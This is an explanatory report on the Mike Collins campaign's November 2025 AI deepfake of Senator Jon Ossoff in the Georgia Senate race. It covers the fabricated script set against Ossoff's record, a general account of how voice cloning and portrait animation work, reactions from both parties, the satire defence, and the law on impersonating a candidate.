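# The Mike Collins Campaign's AI Deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff

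## The Georgia Senate race and political deepfakes before November 2025

On 10 November 2025, the US Senate campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, posted an AI-generated video in which Senator Jon Ossoff, the Democrat Collins hoped to unseat, appears to mock farmers and defend a federal government shutdown. Ossoff never said any of it. The AI-generated ads of September 2026 that show Ossoff having beauty treatments came from a different group, Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate.

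The November 2025 video and the later makeup ads are easy to confuse because both used AI to depict Senator Jon Ossoff during the same race. *Video of Senator Jon Ossoff Saying He Voted To Keep Government Shutdown* (Duke, 2025), a Lead Stories fact-check, traced the November 2025 video to an X account that described itself as the Collins campaign's official team account. The first makeup ad appeared ten months later, on 4 September 2026, according to *Ossoff Holds Virtual Conference as New Makeup Ad Drops* (Buis, 2026).

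### The seat and the candidates

Ossoff, a first-term senator, won his seat in January 2021 in one of two Georgia runoffs that would decide which party controlled the Senate (Fortune, 2026). Donald Trump carried Georgia in 2024, and Ossoff was the only Democratic senator seeking re-election in 2026 in a state Trump had won. That made him the Republicans' top target, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's politics newsletter (*Bipartisan deal to end government shutdown tests Jon Ossoff’s resolve*, 2025).

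In late 2025, Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats and Democrats held 47, counting two independents who caucused with them. Because a Republican vice president would break ties, Democrats needed a net gain of four seats for a majority. If they lost Georgia, they would have needed to gain five seats elsewhere.

Three Republicans were competing to face Ossoff. Collins had represented Georgia's 10th Congressional District since 2023. Buddy Carter, who represented the 1st, was the first to enter the race, after Gov. Brian Kemp decided against running. According to Fox News' *House Republican targets Jon Ossoff in Georgia Senate race ad*, most Republicans had expected Kemp to run. Derek Dooley, a former University of Tennessee football coach, ran as an outsider with Kemp's backing. The primary was scheduled for 19 May 2026. In *What's real and what's not these days in Georgia politics*,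 Georgia columnist Jay Bookman called Collins the frontrunner.

Republicans used the shutdown against each other in the primary as well as against Ossoff. Kemp's political network ran a 15-second digital ad for Dooley that blamed "career politicians" for the closure and grouped Collins and Carter with Ossoff. The ad infuriated Senate Republican leaders. Collins had good reason to blame the shutdown on Ossoff alone, and he had been doing so by conventional means for a month before the deepfake. Briceno (2025), in *Georgia’s Mike Collins needles Ossoff in new ad over shutdown’s toll*, reported on a Collins ad of 10 October that tied Ossoff to delayed flights and unpaid military families. On the day the deepfake came out, Collins also released an ad attacking Dooley for going two decades without voting.

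### The shutdown and Ossoff's vote

The federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, after Congress failed to agree on a funding bill. The House had passed a stopgap to fund the government until 21 November, but it needed 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Republicans had 53 senators, and one of them, Rand Paul of Kentucky, voted against the bill every time. The majority leader, John Thune, therefore needed eight votes from outside his party, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Legislation to End Longest Government Shutdown Now Over to the House*.

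Democrats used that leverage to demand that any bill reopening the government extend enhanced health insurance tax credits, which were due to expire at the end of 2025. The credits lowered premiums for people who bought coverage through the marketplaces of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law. The Democrats' own alternative would have funded the government through 31 October, extended the credits permanently and reversed nearly $1 trillion in cuts to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes.

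Ossoff's votes in these weeks were more mixed than either side's slogans suggest. In September he voted for a Democratic funding bill to extend the credits, and said in his office's *Sen. Ossoff on Republicans Rejecting Government Funding* that he had "voted to keep the government open". Every Republican present voted against that bill. He had voted against the House stopgap 12 times by the time the Senate took up a Republican bill to pay federal employees who were still working. The only Democrats who voted for that bill were Ossoff, Raphael Warnock, Georgia's other Democratic senator, and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, according to Warnock's office's *Warnock Votes to Pay Federal Workers Amid Shutdown*.

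Federal money for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, commonly known as food stamps), which helps low-income households buy groceries, also froze during the shutdown. Kemp chose not to replace it with state funds. Ossoff accused Trump of withholding the benefits.

Seven Democrats and one independent broke the deadlock by joining the Republicans in a procedural vote late on Sunday 9 November. Senate Press Gallery's *Monday, November 10, 2025* (2025) records that the Senate passed the amended bill at 9:26 p.m. the next day, again by 60 votes to 40. The package combined three full-year spending bills with money for everything else through 30 January 2026, and it funded SNAP in full. It did not extend the insurance credits, and Democrats got only the prospect of a separate Senate vote on them in the following weeks. The House agreed on 12 November and Trump signed the bill that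 day, ending the longest shutdown in US history after 42 full days.

Ossoff, Warnock and Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic leader in the Senate, voted no on both days. The Congressional Record lists all three among the 40 nays on Monday's motion to take up the bill. Ossoff gave his reason on Sunday night in his office's *Statement from Sen. Ossoff* (2025), saying that premiums would double for 1.4 million Georgians and that nearly half a million could lose their insurance.

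AccessWDUN's *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown* (2025), a report from a north Georgia news outlet, put the expected rise in marketplace insurers' rates at a median of 18 percent. Ossoff's "double" presumably refers instead to what customers would pay themselves once the credit no longer covered part of the bill. The half-million figure matches an estimate that AccessWDUN also cited, though that estimate runs to 2034.

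Collins had a real vote to attack. If Ossoff's side had prevailed on 10 November, the government would have stayed closed for longer, and a critic could fairly say so. Kemp criticized Ossoff under his own name, writing on X that he "did what Schumer told him to". The AJC's reporters added a less flattering motive than health care, noting that the vote pleased the donors Ossoff needed for an expensive campaign. But nothing Ossoff said supports the indifference to farmers and SNAP recipients that the Collins campaign scripted for him. In a statement the night before the vote, he had complained that SNAP recipients were going without.

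### Deepfakes in politics before the Collins video

A deepfake is video, audio or an image, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something that person did not say or do. The word covers cases that differ a good deal in how far they depart from the truth, and three of them matter in Georgia:

- **Invented speech:** the person speaks words that someone else wrote, as Ossoff appears to do in the Collins video.
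- **Re-voiced quotation:** the person appears to speak words that they really wrote or said in another setting. Senate Republicans' campaign committee did this to Schumer in October 2025.
- **Invented scene:** the imagery places the person in a situation that never happened, with or without speech. The salon treatments in the September 2026 ads are an example.

Ossoff had warned about fabricated speech two years before he was targeted with it. The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, which oversees federal election law, held a hearing on 27 September 2023, transcribed in *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023). Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired it, opened with examples of fakes that were already circulating. In one video, a fake Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Republicans should not be allowed to vote, and nearly 200,000 users saw it in a week. An AI-generated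 image showed Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many Trump supporters came to loathe during the pandemic.

Ossoff raised the matter with Ari Cohn, a free speech lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom. Cohn had testified that AI was an incremental change, that deceptive editing was much older, and that a law aimed at AI alone would miss most of the problem. Ossoff replied that he was worried about someone who "willfully, knowingly, and with extreme realism" depicted a senator, or a senator's challenger, saying things they had never said, so that a viewer could not tell the result from a real recording. He was not worried about subtle mischaracterisation. He said such material was meant to deceive the public, and distinguished it from opinion and caricature.

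Cohn answered with two examples that involved no AI. In 2012 Mitt Romney's presidential campaign cut lines out of a speech by Barack Obama so that Obama seemed to belittle business owners, and critics accused Joe Biden's 2020 campaign of trimming a Trump rally speech so that Trump seemed to call COVID-19 a hoax. Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the Federal Election Commission, thought these examples were permissible because Obama and Trump had spoken those words, however unfairly their opponents used them. He drew the line at "creating words they did not say". Cohn agreed with Ossoff that some fabrications go too far, but doubted that anyone could write a law narrow enough to cover only those.

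At the same hearing, Schumer predicted that campaigns might soon regularly use "totally fabricated but also totally believable images and footage" of candidates.

On the eve of the shutdown, Trump posted a profane, apparently AI-generated video on Truth Social in which Schumer says that nobody likes Democrats anymore, while Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, stands by in a cartoon sombrero and moustache. Schumer's words were invented, but few viewers could have mistaken the video for a real recording.

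A far more realistic deepfake followed on Friday 17 October 2025, when the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the official campaign arm of Senate Republicans, released a 30-second ad on X and YouTube. In the ad, which NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) describes in detail, an AI-generated Schumer grins and repeats the sentence "Every day gets better for us". A narrator then tells viewers that the shutdown is hurting the country and that Democrats love it.

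Schumer really had said the sentence, to the political news site Punchbowl News for a 9 October article. But Punchbowl published only text, so Schumer's face, voice and grin in the ad are all fabricated. The ad also left out the rest of his remark, in which he said that Democrats had prepared for a fight over health care and that Republicans had wrongly expected them to give in within a day or two. In full, the remark is a boast about tactics, but the ad makes Schumer seem delighted that the government was shut down.

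The NRSC disclosed its use of AI in the ad with a small transparent watermark in the bottom right-hand corner, showing the committee's logo and the words "AI GENERATED". On YouTube, the ad also carried the platform's label for altered or synthetic content. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that people scrolling quickly through social media were unlikely to find the watermark clear or obvious.

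Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, defended the ad by saying "These are Chuck Schumer's own words" and that the video let voters see and hear how proud he was of the shutdown. The words were Schumer's, but the video was not evidence of his pride, because nobody outside the interview had seen or heard how he delivered the line and the NRSC made up the delivery. Farid pointed out that the committee could have put the quotation on screen over a photograph, as campaigns often do. Some reporters at right-leaning outlets were also uneasy, including Ramsey Touchberry of the Washington Examiner, who wrote that he had not seen the NRSC go so far as to fake video of an opponent before. Rodriguez told critics on X to "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose".

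The Ossoff video followed less than four weeks later. The Collins campaign pointed out to AccessWDUN that the NRSC and the White House had also used AI to make videos. But the Collins video combined invented words with a realistic look, which neither of the earlier videos did. The NRSC's video looked realistic, but Schumer had actually spoken the sentence it used, whereas Collins's staff wrote Ossoff's lines. Trump's video put invented words in Schumer's mouth, but it was obviously fake.

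## What the November 2025 video showed and how it was made

The Collins video looked realistic because the campaign animated a photograph of Ossoff, his official Senate portrait from soon after his election, so that he seems to talk to the viewer. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025), the columnist Patricia Murphy pointed out that he even has the Senate pin in his lapel. The voice is synthetic, and the campaign wrote the whole script. The video made Collins the first major Georgia candidate to use a deepfake against an opponent, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters back AI rules as campaigns’ fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns* (2026).

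### The script and the post

The fake Ossoff is the only speaker in the clip. The script is about 60 words long, which takes less than half a minute to say at an ordinary pace.

The AI-generated Ossoff greets the viewer, gives his name and title, and says, "I just voted to keep the government shut down." He says that people say this will hurt farmers, but he wouldn't know because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram". He then doubts that any SNAP recipients come to "my New York or California fundraisers" and concludes, "So, who cares?" Finally, he says he voted that way because Schumer told him it was a good idea and he "could never say no to my boss".

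Murphy and AccessWDUN left out the Schumer line when they described the video, but it appears in the full transcript that Duke published. The line matters because the campaign repeated it in the video's caption, which claimed that Schumer liked the idea of a shutdown and that Ossoff could not refuse "his boss or far-left donors".

The campaign made the same accusation in the caption, under its own name, and in the video, in Ossoff's voice. Readers of the caption can discount the accusation because they know an opponent wrote it, but viewers who believe the video think Ossoff is confessing and have no reason to discount what he says.

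Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who studies deepfakes, told PolitiFact (2023) that an imitated voice is more of a problem when "the text is fake and the message harmful".

### The script beside the record

The opening line is the most accurate part of the script, since Ossoff had twice voted against the deal to reopen the government. But "voted to keep the government shut down" is how an opponent would describe those votes, and the Republican NRSC (2025) had already accused him of voting "12 times to keep the government closed". A viewer who believed the line was real would have learned correctly how he voted, but would also have thought that he described the vote in his opponents' terms, without mentioning health insurance premiums.

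The farm line has no such basis. Capitol Beat's *Ossoff pushing for long-awaited Hurricane Helene relief* (2025) describes a letter about aid for Georgia's farmers that Ossoff sent in July 2025 to the US agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, and the state's agriculture commissioner, Tyler Harper. Hurricane Helene had struck Georgia in September 2024, and Congress had approved disaster aid for farmers that December. Ossoff asked why the federal and state governments still had not completed the agreement needed to pay out a block grant. He also wrote that many of the worst-hit farmers did not qualify for the aid already on offer, and passed on what they had told him.

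*Over a Year Since Passing Hurricane Helene Relief, Sen. Ossoff Presses USDA*, a release from Ossoff's office, also credits him with helping to pass the aid, $21 billion for farmers in Georgia and across the Southeast, and puts Georgia's block grant at $531 million. A senator's press office will naturally emphasize his part in a large bill. Neither the letter nor the aid proves that he spends much time on farms, but he had relayed farmers' complaints to two agriculture officials four months earlier, so he could not truthfully say that he "wouldn't know" about their troubles.

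The SNAP line combines a claim that Ossoff raises money in New York and California with a claim that he is indifferent to Georgians on food aid. The first is plausible because senators in close races raise money all over the country, and Ossoff's race was among the closest. But Duke, Murphy and AccessWDUN all repeated the line without comparing it with his campaign finance reports, so their coverage does not establish how much he raised in either state or whether he held events there. Even if he held many fundraisers there, that would not be evidence for the second claim.

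Ossoff's actions on SNAP in the preceding weeks point the other way. In October the Agriculture Department, which runs the program, told states to stop processing benefits for November. Ossoff and other Democratic senators wrote to Rollins in protest. Rough Draft Atlanta (2025) reported that they urged the department to use its contingency funds and its power to transfer money. Ossoff's office, in *Sens. Ossoff, Rev. Warnock Push Trump Admin to Sustain SNAP Program*, added that Rollins had claimed the program would "run out of money in two weeks".

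Republicans still blamed Ossoff for the freeze. The NRSC said that he was playing politics with SNAP benefits and that nearly 1.3 million Georgians, more than 500,000 of them children, were at risk of going hungry because of him. The criticism is partly fair, because the deal he opposed in November funded SNAP in full. He wanted the administration to pay the benefits by other means while he held out for the insurance credits, and a voter could reasonably think that this put other people's groceries at too much risk. But he had publicly asked for the benefits to continue, so he had not responded to the freeze with "who cares".

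The last line, about never refusing Schumer, turns a common Republican attack into a false absolute claim. Ossoff did vote with Schumer against the November deal. But in October, less than three weeks before the video came out, he voted for the Republican bill to pay federal employees. That vote went against Schumer's urging, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Ossoff, Warnock break with Democrats on bill to pay essential workers*, though Ossoff still agreed with his party's leaders that Republicans should negotiate over the insurance credits.

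Stephen Lawson, a Republican operative allied with Collins, attacked the same vote under his own name in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *For Ossoff and Georgia Democrats, the shutdown fight is the message* (2025), published the day after the video. He said that Democrats were "rolling the dice" with people's livelihoods, and that Georgians with delayed flights or missed benefits would remember it. Lawson made many of the same points as the video, including the harm to people on benefits, but without the contempt.

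### How a portrait becomes a talking video

The tool the campaign used is not publicly known. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1264* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists only "deepfake technology" and "synthetic audio generation technology".

Collins had already posted an AI-generated video earlier in 2025 to promote Georgia cotton. It showed his face on a male model's denim-clad body. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Rep Hops on Sydney Sweeney Jeans Craze With Bizarre Ad* reported that a pro-Trump meme creator helped with it. It is unknown whether the same person worked on the Ossoff video.

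The general method is well understood, though. Software of this kind usually makes the voice first, because the lips have to follow the sound.

Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to produce synthetic speech that imitates their voice. A senator's voice is easy to clone because floor speeches, hearings and interviews provide hours of clear audio, and by 2025 some commercial systems needed less than a minute. A neural network trained on the speech of many people converts the recording into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding. The numbers represent features that stay much the same whatever the person is saying, such as pitch, accent and vocal texture, so the operator can apply the voice to any text.

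The operator then types in a script. In a common design, a second network converts the text into a sequence of speech sounds and predicts how strong each frequency should be at each instant, using the speaker embedding to match the target's voice. A third network turns those predictions into a sound wave. Many newer systems instead predict short codes for compressed audio, one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words. In both designs, the software sets the pauses and emphasis, and the operator can rerun a line until it sounds right. A campaign could also have someone read the script aloud and use software to convert that voice into the senator's.

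To animate the face, the software first locates the eyes, mouth and outline of the head in the still portrait. It divides the new soundtrack into slices, one for each frame of video, typically 25 or 30 a second. For each slice it predicts a matching mouth shape, such as closed lips for a "b" or an "m" and rounded lips for an "oo". It adds blinks and slight head movements, then redraws the portrait with the features in their new positions. Some programs bend the original image, while others generate new frames, using the portrait as a guide to what the person looks like.

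One photograph does not show everything that a moving face would, so the software has to make up the rest, such as the inside of the mouth or, if the head turns, the side of the face. Small movements leave less to make up and less to get wrong, which is one reason talking portraits often look stiff.

Brian Magerko, a professor of digital media at Georgia Tech, said in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *It's deepfake season. Here's how to spot AI in political ads* (2025) that the fake Ossoff just stands there, his head barely moving from side to side. Real people shift their posture and gaze, change expression, and move when they breathe. Magerko said the software of the time lost many of these details. He thought anyone "paying attention in the slightest" could tell that AI had made the video.

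### Who might have believed it

Others were less sure that viewers would notice the video was fake. Bookman, a columnist who knew this, wrote that it "looks real" and "sounds real", and expected some voters to believe it. Richard Elliot, a reporter for the Atlanta station WSB-TV, was less emphatic about Ossoff's simulated voice, saying on air that it "even sounds a bit like him", a remark recorded in the Democratic Party of Georgia's *Eric Von Haessler*. Nathan Price, a political scientist at the University of North Georgia, told WSB-TV (2025) that he and Elliot might recognise such a video as fake but that "some people are going to believe what they see".

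Magerko was probably confident partly because he has studied AI for decades and the newspaper had asked him to look for faults. Someone scrolling on a phone sees a small picture for a few seconds and has no particular reason to check Ossoff's breathing.

Murphy learned of the video from a friend, who called her that week and asked, "Did you see that Ossoff video about the shutdown?" The friend found it hard to believe that Ossoff would say such things, but wasn't certain enough to dismiss the clip as a fake. Murphy had not seen it and had to look for it. She thought the picture looked "real enough" and that only the words gave reason to doubt it, because they were so over the top.

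If that is right, the crudeness of the script was viewers' main protection. A campaign that wanted to deceive people could have written something milder. Then the words would not have revealed the fake, and most viewers would not have spotted it from the picture. The friend is a single case, so we can't infer from her how many Georgians were deceived.

### The label on a phone

The video carried an AI disclosure. Duke found the words "This video is AI-generated" in very small letters in the lower right-hand corner.

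On a phone, that corner was hard to see. Murphy found that X laid the text of the post over the label. To read the notice, she had to tap the video to make it full screen, then tap again to hide the caption. Anyone who skipped either step could hear the whole clip without seeing the label. Six months later, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that critics had also complained that the notice was barely legible on a phone.

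The campaign may not have planned the overlap, since X controls how its app displays a post. But staff chose the notice's size and position, and they could have quickly checked how it looked on a phone. They could also have put the notice in the caption, where viewers would have seen it, or had the fake Ossoff say it aloud.

The disclaimer's wording was also sparse. The newspaper later reported that it marked the video "as a spoof", but the label that Duke photographed does not contain that word. The label states only that AI generated the video. It does not mention satire, which became the Georgia Republican Party's defence of the ad, or that Ossoff never spoke the lines. By late 2025 campaigns were also using AI for harmless purposes, such as the video of Collins in denim, so a viewer who found the label would still have had to work out that the speech was fiction. Magerko said that parody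 needs "a little wink" to let the audience in on the joke, and that he saw none in the video.

### Where the video appeared, and when

The campaign posted the video on X from @TeamOverhaulGA, an account named Mike Collins War Room. Collins's own campaign account reposted it, and Murphy found it there.

The reporters who covered the video that month gave no view count, so it is unclear how many people saw it there. They also did not report that the campaign paid to promote it. There is no evidence that it ran as a television commercial, and although news outlets and the campaign called it an "ad", that word does not show that anyone bought advertising space for it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025) quotes the campaign as saying it was "very pleased our ad got people talking". Television viewers may still have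 seen the video in the news, since Elliot's remark, "that's not Jon Ossoff", suggests that WSB-TV showed at least part of it in its report.

Collins released the video on Monday, 10 November 2025. Duke gives that date, and AccessWDUN, writing before the House voted that Wednesday to reopen the government, says he released it on Monday. Murphy's column was online by 12 November, and the newspaper printed the campaign's "our ad" statement on the 14th. CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff* (2025), from the network's Atlanta station, followed around 21 November.

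Incident 1264 in the AI Incident Database is also dated 10 November. Its editor, Daniel Atherton, drew on Murphy's column and the CBS article, so the entry is not independent evidence. Atherton wrote that the campaign "allegedly created and posted" the video, but nobody involved disputes that. The campaign told reporters that the ad was its own and that it would keep using such methods.

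## How the campaigns, parties and commentators responded

The Collins campaign defended the video as a new way of reaching voters. Within two days of the post, a spokesman told AccessWDUN and Atlanta Journal-Constitution columnist Patricia Murphy, in nearly identical statements, that technology was creating new ways to communicate and that the campaign would be "at the forefront" in using tactics that "pierce through lopsided legacy media coverage".

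Distrust of the press is a reason for a candidate to address voters directly, but it doesn't explain why Collins needed Ossoff's voice. He could address them under his own name, as he had in his October ad about delayed flights and unpaid military families.

On Friday 14 November the Collins campaign told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would "continue to use all methods permissible under the law" to show that Ossoff was "a far-left lackey for Chuck Schumer". The video was legal, according to WSB-TV, so the campaign was in effect reserving the right to do the same again. The campaign also said that the ad had people talking about Ossoff and the shutdown, although much of the coverage was about the deepfake.

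Collins was more casual, calling the video "just new technology, a new way to campaign" in a remark that Bookman quoted on 20 November. He also said there would be a lot more of it. But his critics mainly objected to the words he had put in Ossoff's mouth, and he could have done that without AI by hiring an impressionist.

### The Democrats' reply and the no-deepfake pledge

The Georgia Democratic Party accused Collins of trying to deceive voters. Its spokesperson told Murphy that Collins should instead "explain why he supports doubling Georgians' health insurance premiums". This description was also loaded, though the party made the charge in its own name. The dispute in Congress was about whether to extend expiring tax credits, and opposing an extension is not the same as wanting premiums to double.

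The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked each leading Senate campaign to rule out deepfakes that invent or misattribute an opponent's words or actions "to mislead voters". Only Ossoff's campaign agreed. An aide said that a candidate would need such a video only if he doubted he could win on his own, and that "Georgians don't take well to people who lie to them".

Derek Dooley's campaign mocked Collins for "shooting himself in the foot" and said it would take a political outsider to beat Ossoff, "not AI video distractions". Connor Whitney, a Dooley aide, called the episode a preview of a general election with Collins as the nominee. Dooley's campaign treated the deepfake as a rival's blunder, but it did not answer the newspaper's question or rule out making a deepfake itself. Buddy Carter's campaign did not respond, and Collins's replied with its promise to use every legal method.

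The words "to mislead voters" at the end of the question narrowed the commitment. A campaign could have agreed to it and still made a deepfake that it considered an obvious joke, which is how the Georgia Republican Party soon described Collins's video. If the Collins campaign saw the video the same way, it could have agreed without giving anything up. But it may have had other reasons to refuse. Agreeing would have looked like an admission of guilt, and Democrats would have accused Collins of breaking his word the next time he used AI.

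Ossoff appears to have kept his pledge. In May 2026 the Atlanta Journal-Constitution surveyed Georgia candidates' use of AI and described no deepfake by his campaign, and no later report of one is known. Republicans would have had strong reason to publicise a breach, especially in September 2026, when Ossoff accused Collins of having used deepfakes to lie to voters. He made the accusation while objecting to Senate Leadership Fund's makeup ad, in remarks transcribed in Grabien's *Sen. Ossoff on AI-Generated Deepfake of Him in Campaign Ad*.

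But the pledge left Ossoff free to mislead voters in older ways. *Did Mike Collins ‘admit’ that Trump was in the Epstein files* (Brasch, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, examined a June 2026 Ossoff ad about Collins and the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. PolitiFact rated the ad's claim Mostly False because the ad left out critical facts. Ari Cohn had raised this kind of problem with Ossoff at the 2023 Senate hearing.

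### Criticism from the right

Several conservative broadcasters and activists also condemned the video. Most of their remarks are known through the Democratic Party of Georgia, which compiled them in a video called "Dirtbag Deepfake" and published short excerpts as text.

The Democratic Party of Georgia, which had an obvious interest in showing Republicans at odds, promoted Dooley's insult in a release titled *Republican Derek Dooley’s campaign mocked Collins for ‘shooting himself in the foot’* (2025). The release also disparaged Dooley as a "failed and fired" football coach.

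The quotations are probably accurate, because the party posted recordings along with the text. The Journal-Constitution also included the "dirtbag" remark in its own reporting in May 2026. But the party had no reason to include anyone who liked the ad, and full recordings of the original broadcasts are hard to find, so it is unclear what else the speakers said about Collins or whether other hosts defended him.

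Shelley Wynter, a host on the Atlanta radio station WSB, called the video "another misstep" that showed the campaign's immaturity, and asked why Collins couldn't just "stand on the ideas". Martha Zoller, a talk show host, told Lori Geary of WSB-TV that neither she nor any of her listeners liked it. Jenny Beth Martin, president of the activist group Tea Party Patriots, said she would be offended if someone did this to her.

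Eric Von Haessler, another WSB radio host, was much angrier. In the longer excerpts in the Democratic Party of Georgia's *Dirt bag number one spineless right wing radio commentator slams Mike Collins*, he argued that a candidate who ignores limits cannot expect anyone to respect them for his sake. He said somebody should make "the most heinous AI of Mike Collins", and that they would still go to heaven because Collins "did it first". The Democrats listed this call for retaliation among their key quotes, an awkward choice given their own candidate's pledge.

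In a letter to the Journal-Constitution on 19 November, Alan Foster, a self-described "fellow Republican", feared the retaliation that Von Haessler was inviting. In excerpts that the Democratic Party of Georgia (2025) republished, he predicted a "tit-for-tat volley of fabrications" and said Collins might not understand what he had unleashed until someone faked a video of him.

The video was also awkward for two Republican state representatives, Todd Jones and Brad Thomas, who had endorsed Collins for the Senate while leading an effort in the Georgia legislature to restrict deceptive political deepfakes. Jones told Murphy that voters have to know what a candidate "actually believes", which is hard to reconcile with the Ossoff video. She quoted no direct criticism of Collins from either man.

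Murphy also found that other campaign operatives around Georgia were impressed by the video. She took this as a sign that more would follow.

### The satire defence

Josh McKoon, the chair of the Georgia Republican Party, told CBS News' Atlanta station that the ad was "clearly labeled as AI-generated satire", a defence that the Collins campaign had not made in its statements to the newspapers. He said the claim that it was meant to deceive was a "desperate talking point" from Democrats who were "terrified of losing power". Ossoff's campaign said the ad was an intentional attempt to mislead voters.

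Calling the video satire had a practical advantage because the First Amendment strongly protects satire of public officials. But McKoon was wrong about the label. The small notice did not mention satire, and X's caption covered it on phones. His mistake does not settle whether the video was satire, because plenty of satire carries no label.

Satire normally has a target that the audience recognises, exaggerates that target's faults, and signals in some way that it isn't literal. The video's target was a sitting senator. It mocked him for a vote he had just cast and drew on the familiar Republican charge that he answered to Schumer and to wealthy donors. Satirists have long mocked politicians for how they vote.

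The script was also exaggerated. A senator from Georgia would be unlikely to say he has "only seen a farm on Instagram", and the line is recognisable as a joke.

People recognize exaggeration only when they find it implausible. Charles Bullock, an emeritus professor of political science at the University of Georgia, told WSB-TV that some voters might hear a very negative ad like this as confirmation of what they already thought of the candidate, now "come out of his own mouth". Nothing in the script is obviously a joke to a voter who already believes that Ossoff despises farmers. The campaign also repeated the line about Schumer as a serious accusation in the video's caption, so even a careful viewer could not easily tell where the exaggeration began.

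The video did much less than conventional parody to signal that it was a joke. Brian Magerko, a Georgia Tech professor, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that "Parody requires us to be in on it". When *Saturday Night Live* imitates a Trump ad, he said, viewers know they are watching a comedy show. An impressionist also has a different face from the politician, and a cartoonist distorts the politician's features, so the audience can tell the imitation from the real person. The Collins campaign removed those differences by using Ossoff's official portrait and an imitation of his voice. Magerko said the ad was "presented as authentic".

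He also thought that anyone paying attention would see that AI had made the clip. This helps McKoon less than it may seem to, because viewers can recognise AI without knowing that the words are invented. The NRSC's October video of Schumer was AI-generated and carried a label, but Schumer really had said the sentence in it. A viewer who had seen that ad could reasonably have taken the Ossoff video for another real quotation with artificial pictures.

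The account's name, Mike Collins War Room, was probably a better signal than the label, because viewers could tell from it that the video came from an opponent. That signal is easily lost when people download a clip or describe it to a friend.

News coverage of an ad can also leave out its AI label. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI is coming for your kids and votes. Georgia should act now* (2025), another column by Murphy, describes an NRSC ad from December with AI-generated sportscasters. Both the ad and its press release disclosed the use of AI, but a Newsmax story about the ad the next day did not mention the AI use.

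The best case for Collins starts with his campaign's openness. It posted the video from its own account, included a notice and admitted authorship as soon as reporters asked. The script mocked a real vote in lines too absurd for a politician to say seriously. A large disclaimer usually weakens a joke, and a rule that satire must look unrealistic would also apply to comedians, who can use the same software.

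The case against Collins is that the ad did more damage if people believed it, because they would mistake an opponent's insult for Ossoff's own confession. The campaign made that confession look and sound real and gave viewers little warning that it was fake. Ossoff did not object to caricature itself, and had distinguished it from this kind of realistic imitation at the 2023 hearing.

In *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies* (2025), Davina Hurt and Ann Skeet, who work on government and leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, take the case against the video further. They argue that a sufficiently realistic AI video of something that never happened stops being satire and becomes a false representation. That goes too far, because a mock documentary can look real and still be satire if its audience knows what it is. They also write that "a disclaimer on a lie does not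 undo the lie". That fairly describes the notice on the Collins video, which told viewers how the campaign had made the clip but did not correct the false quotation. A prominent statement that Ossoff never said these words would have undone most of the lie.

Hurt and Skeet also complain that satire was meant to check the powerful, and that politicians now use it as a tool of power. This criticism fits Trump's video of himself dumping what looks like excrement on protesters, which they also discuss, better than it fits a challenger mocking an incumbent senator.

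McKoon had a reasonable defence of the script, but not of the way the campaign presented it. If the ad was only satire, it should still have worked on viewers who knew that Ossoff never spoke the lines. To some extent it would have, as a sketch about an out-of-touch senator. A clear label would therefore have done the campaign little harm, and it is hard to see why the notice was so small. The size of the notice does not prove that the campaign meant to deceive anyone, because it may simply have been habit. Campaigns put most disclosures in small print, and the NRSC had done much the same with its Schumer ad.

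### What commentators expected next

Nathan Price, a political scientist at the University of North Georgia, told WSB-TV, "I think this is the future of negative campaigning." He expected such ads to have a big effect on the 2026 midterms, but also thought that "we'll catch up to this".

Bookman was less sure that the tactic would spread. He expected many more such videos if this one worked and voters did not punish Collins for it, but he hoped Americans were losing patience with chaos. In his view, politicians had always stretched the truth but had treated fake quotations and photographs as out of bounds. The Collins campaign, he thought, seemed to believe that new technology meant those rules no longer applied.

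Bookman also worried that fakes would make people doubt real footage. His column opens with a genuine clip of Marjorie Taylor Greene, the combative Georgia congresswoman, apologising for her part in "toxic politics". The apology was so unlike her that he joked about whether to believe it. A politician caught on camera saying something damaging could exploit the same doubt by calling the recording a deepfake.

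Magerko thought the public's reaction would decide whether such videos became acceptable. He imagined some voters finding the ad "really low" and turning against Collins, and others liking him more because he was willing to fight dirty.

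## What federal law, Georgia law and platform rules allowed

The Collins campaign's promise to use "all methods permissible under the law" ruled out very little. In October 2026, almost a year after the Ossoff video, Solender reported for Axios that no federal law specifically regulated AI-generated political ads and that Georgia did not require campaigns to disclose their use of AI (*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, 2026). That left older laws on impersonation and defamation, which were poorly suited to such a video.

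### The federal ban on impersonating a candidate

The closest federal law is the Federal Election Campaign Act's ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation", which covers impersonation and fundraising. Federal candidates and their agents may not fraudulently present themselves as speaking or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. A candidate who sent voters an offensive letter on an opponent's letterhead would break this rule. The fundraising rule applies to everyone, but only if they pose as acting for a candidate or party to ask for money.

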